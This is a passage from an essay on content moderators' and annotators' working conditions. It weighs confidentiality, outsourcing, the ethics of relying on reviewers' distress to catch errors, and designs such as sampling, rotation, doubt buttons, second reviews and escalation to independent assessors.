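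### Confidentiality and outsourcing

A nurse who asks for a consultation works in the same hospital as the people who can change its practices. Many moderators and annotators, by contrast, work for a contractor in another country and have signed agreements that restrict what they can say about the job.

Some secrecy is justified. OpenAI's reviewers read private conversations, and users would rightly object if reviewers described those conversations to friends. But a confidentiality agreement can protect users' identities without stopping workers from reporting a problem. The Sama worker who said that people didn't know they were recording revealed a serious fault without identifying anybody. Even so, according to Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), one of the men who met the Swedish reporters in a Nairobi hotel could have lost everything if his employer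 had found out.

Secrecy can also make the work more harmful. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton interviewed people who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Cognizant in Arizona. They said their confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing the job's emotional toll even with people close to them, which left them more isolated.

Outsourcing adds people who can fail to pass a concern on. An annotator might tell a team leader, who tells a manager at the contractor, who tells the client's contract manager, who tells the team that designs the product. If each of these four people passes on half of the concerns they have or hear about, the designers learn about one in 16. The two managers may also know little about the work. The contractor has a financial reason not to report bad news to a client that can end the contract.

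Companies could let contractors' staff bypass this chain. OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy for raising concerns in January, the month before the shooting. The policy applies to OpenAI's "extended workforce" as well as its employees, and it covers concerns about the technology's safety and social impact. On paper, that is much better than anything the Kenyan workers seem to have had. But it wouldn't necessarily have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, since the employees who wanted to call the police had reportedly already taken their concern to the company's leaders. A reporting channel makes sure leaders know about a concern, but somebody else has to be able to reopen the question if they disagree with it.

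### The objection to using people as detectors

Even if reviewers' distress does help to find mistakes, there is a powerful moral objection to relying on it, which is that nobody should be injured so that mistakes can be found.

Many useful jobs injure people, but the injury usually contributes nothing to the work. Burning his hands doesn't help a firefighter put out a fire, so his employer can give him better gloves without making him less effective. If a moderator's suffering were what let her detect harmful material, anything that protected her from it would make her worse at her job. Her employer would then have a reason to want her to suffer, and might withhold treatment that worked or replace her when she recovered. The employer would be using her as an instrument in a way that employers don't when they expose workers to the ordinary risks of dangerous work.

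A moderator's consent would not settle whether it is acceptable to harm her. Someone in Nairobi with few other prospects may take the job because she has to, and confidentiality agreements make it harder for her to learn beforehand how it affected previous moderators. The benefits go mostly to richer users who will never know who she is. Even if questionnaires greatly overstate how many moderators have PTSD, a warning system that depends on making some of them ill would be hard to justify.

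We let soldiers and detectives risk psychological injury to protect others, and a moderator who identifies a child being abused may save that child from years of suffering. In the gravest cases, this justifies asking well-supported volunteers to accept the risk, but not preserving their distress because it is useful. We think detectives are owed proper training, medical care and the freedom to move to other work, and nobody suggests keeping them traumatised so that they will investigate better.

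The objection is also compatible with listening to people who are already exposed. If an employer still requires a reviewer to watch a video, ignoring her alarm doesn't spare her any injury, and it wastes what she noticed.

### Can mild unease be separated from lasting harm?

The most hopeful answer to the objection is that the useful part of a reviewer's distress is different from the harmful part. Dana needs to feel that something is wrong for the few seconds in which she judges the clip, but she doesn't need to dream about it later.

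One experiment suggests that it may be possible to reduce an aftereffect of distressing material without erasing what a person knows. In 2009 Emily Holmes and colleagues showed 40 people a film of injuries and deaths, and half an hour later had some of them play the computer game Tetris for ten minutes. Those who played had fewer flashbacks over the next week than those who didn't, but recognised scenes from the film just as well. The game also couldn't have altered a verdict that a viewer had given before playing. But the participants weren't moderators and watched only one short film. A game after every shift might do much less for someone who sees hundreds of such scenes a week.

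Support for moderators is probably less likely to change their verdicts if it begins after the shift. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2012 that people who reinterpreted their emotional reactions to disgusting but harmless acts condemned those acts less. Moderators who use a similar technique while deciding may reach different verdicts, perhaps better ones when the act is harmless.

Spence and DeMarco's survey also offers indirect evidence that reviewers can stay alarmed without being injured. Weekly viewers of distressing content were hardly more distressed than people who rarely saw any, though they presumably still reacted to what they saw. But Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which better red-teamers felt worse about themselves. If the people who notice most also suffer most, an employer can't keep the detection and avoid the harm just by choosing staff carefully.

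None of these researchers measured unease about individual items and lasting distress in the same reviewers. An employer could ask 300 new moderators to record any unease at a sample of clips already known to show wrongdoing or to be harmless, then follow their health for a year. If the moderators whose unease best distinguished the two kinds of clip became no more distressed than the rest, keeping reviewers' alarm without injuring them would look realistic. At present it is a reasonable hope, and there is better evidence for reducing flashbacks than for preserving moral judgement.

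### Small samples and limits on exposure

An employer could soften most of the material in the queue and show reviewers a small random sample in its original form. This could work because a bad rule produces many bad verdicts, so someone may need to notice the rule only once.

Suppose 200 moderators review 200,000 items a day, and the employer leaves 5% unsoftened, or 50 items per person per day. Suppose also that a bad rule allows one kind of cruelty, and that reviewers object to one in ten of the clips of it they see unsoftened and to none they see softened.

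| How common the cruel clips are | Average wait for an objection, all originals | Average wait, 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| One item in 2,000 | About a tenth of a day | 2 days |
| One item in 200,000 | 10 days | 200 days |

Removing 95% of the exposure justifies a delay of two days, but not one of 200 days if the clips show something grave. The sample also doesn't help with mistakes about individual items in the other 95% of the queue. The employer could include more originals from new kinds of material, where reactions seem to be strongest and rules weakest. No published experiment seems to have tested such a sample, although one could use the tools from the trials of blur and greyscale.

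Limits on exposure and rotation between queues leave the item as it is and reduce how much distressing material each person sees. An employer with 100 people who review violent material every day could train 400 more and give each of the 500 one day a week. If daily exposure caused the extra distress that Spence and DeMarco found among daily viewers in their survey, rotation would remove most of the harm. If it didn't, the employer would have exposed 400 more people for little benefit. The survey can't show which is true, and no one has properly tested how rotation affects distress or detection. Unions' demands for strict limits are still reasonable, because an employer shouldn't need a trial before reducing a plausible cause of injury.

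### Recording doubts and looking again

The simplest design is a button marked "something is wrong", separate from the verdict. Dana could apply the rule, leave the clip up and still record her doubt without hurting her accuracy score. Her employer would learn about objections that otherwise go unrecorded when she presses "leave up". She could also add a note about who is being harmed, to help a colleague check her concern.

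Hospitals have come close to testing this with nurses' worry scores and with the CONCERN trial, in which fewer patients died in the units that used the software. The button is untested in content moderation. Its main drawback is the time it takes to follow up. If a moderator reviews 1,500 items in a shift and doubts 12.5% of them, as Dana does in the earlier example, a colleague who spends a minute on each doubt needs just over three hours. An employer could follow up only the ten strongest doubts per shift, which would take ten minutes, and analyse the rest for patterns. It would also have to adjust Dana's quota for the time she spends on the button, or she wouldn't use it.

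A recorded doubt should lead to a second review by someone who hasn't seen the first verdict or the software's suggestion. Otherwise the second reviewer may just agree with them. The second reviewer is also exposed to the material, so rechecking everything would double the total exposure, while rechecking only the doubtful 12.5% would increase it by 12.5%.

Breast screening provides good evidence that second looks can be selective. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) compared standard practice, where two radiologists read every scan, with screening where AI software chose which scans needed two readers. Screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.1 under standard practice, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The software also marked suspicious areas, which may explain the extra cancers found. A moderation company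 would have no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether a reviewer was right, and if software alone chose which items got a second look, nobody would recheck the ones it was confidently wrong about. So reviewers' doubts should also be able to trigger a second look. A reflection machine could help the second reviewer by asking questions instead of suggesting an answer.

### Who should be able to stop a decision?

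The strongest design gives reviewers power to act on their alarm. The best test of something similar, the MERIT trial (2005), had discouraging results. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced emergency teams that staff could call if they were seriously worried about a patient, even if the patient met no other criterion. Staff at these hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same in both groups (5.3 and 5.9 per 1,000). Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria, so permission to act may not be enough to make people use it.

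A reviewer's power should depend on whether others can undo what she does. If Dana delays a wrestling video for an hour, she does little harm. An officer who postpones a strike on a building can usually approve it the next day, though not if the target is about to attack someone. In both cases it makes sense to let one person impose a short delay and require somebody else to confirm it.

Calling the police about a ChatGPT user is different because the decision can't easily be reversed and may bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story. Letting any reviewer do it alone would be dangerous. Reviewers could instead have the power to send a disputed case to an independent threat assessor, who would have to decide within a day and wouldn't report to the company's leaders. That would have addressed the alleged failure at OpenAI without assuming that the most alarmed person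 is right. No one appears to have tested this at an AI company.

### Reports from the people affected

The people harmed usually care most and know more about the facts, so reports from users might make reviewers' alarm unnecessary. Evidence from medicine partly supports this. Among the Belgian children, a parent's worry was strongly linked to the doctors' gut feelings. In England's health service, a scheme called Martha's Rule lets patients and families ask a different team for an urgent review. It is named after a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 when staff didn't act on her parents' concerns. Health officials credit the scheme with many potentially life-saving changes in treatment, but without a comparison group they can't say how many staff would have made anyway.

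In both 2026 cases, however, the people at risk couldn't have complained in time. The pupils in Tumbler Ridge didn't know what someone had typed into ChatGPT eight months earlier. People the glasses recorded in their bathrooms didn't know that workers in Nairobi were watching. Meta could fix part of this by notifying wearers whenever a person reviews their footage and letting them see and delete the clip. Notifying a bystander would be much harder, because Meta may not know who she is. The annotator may be the only person who knows about the recording of her and can object to it.
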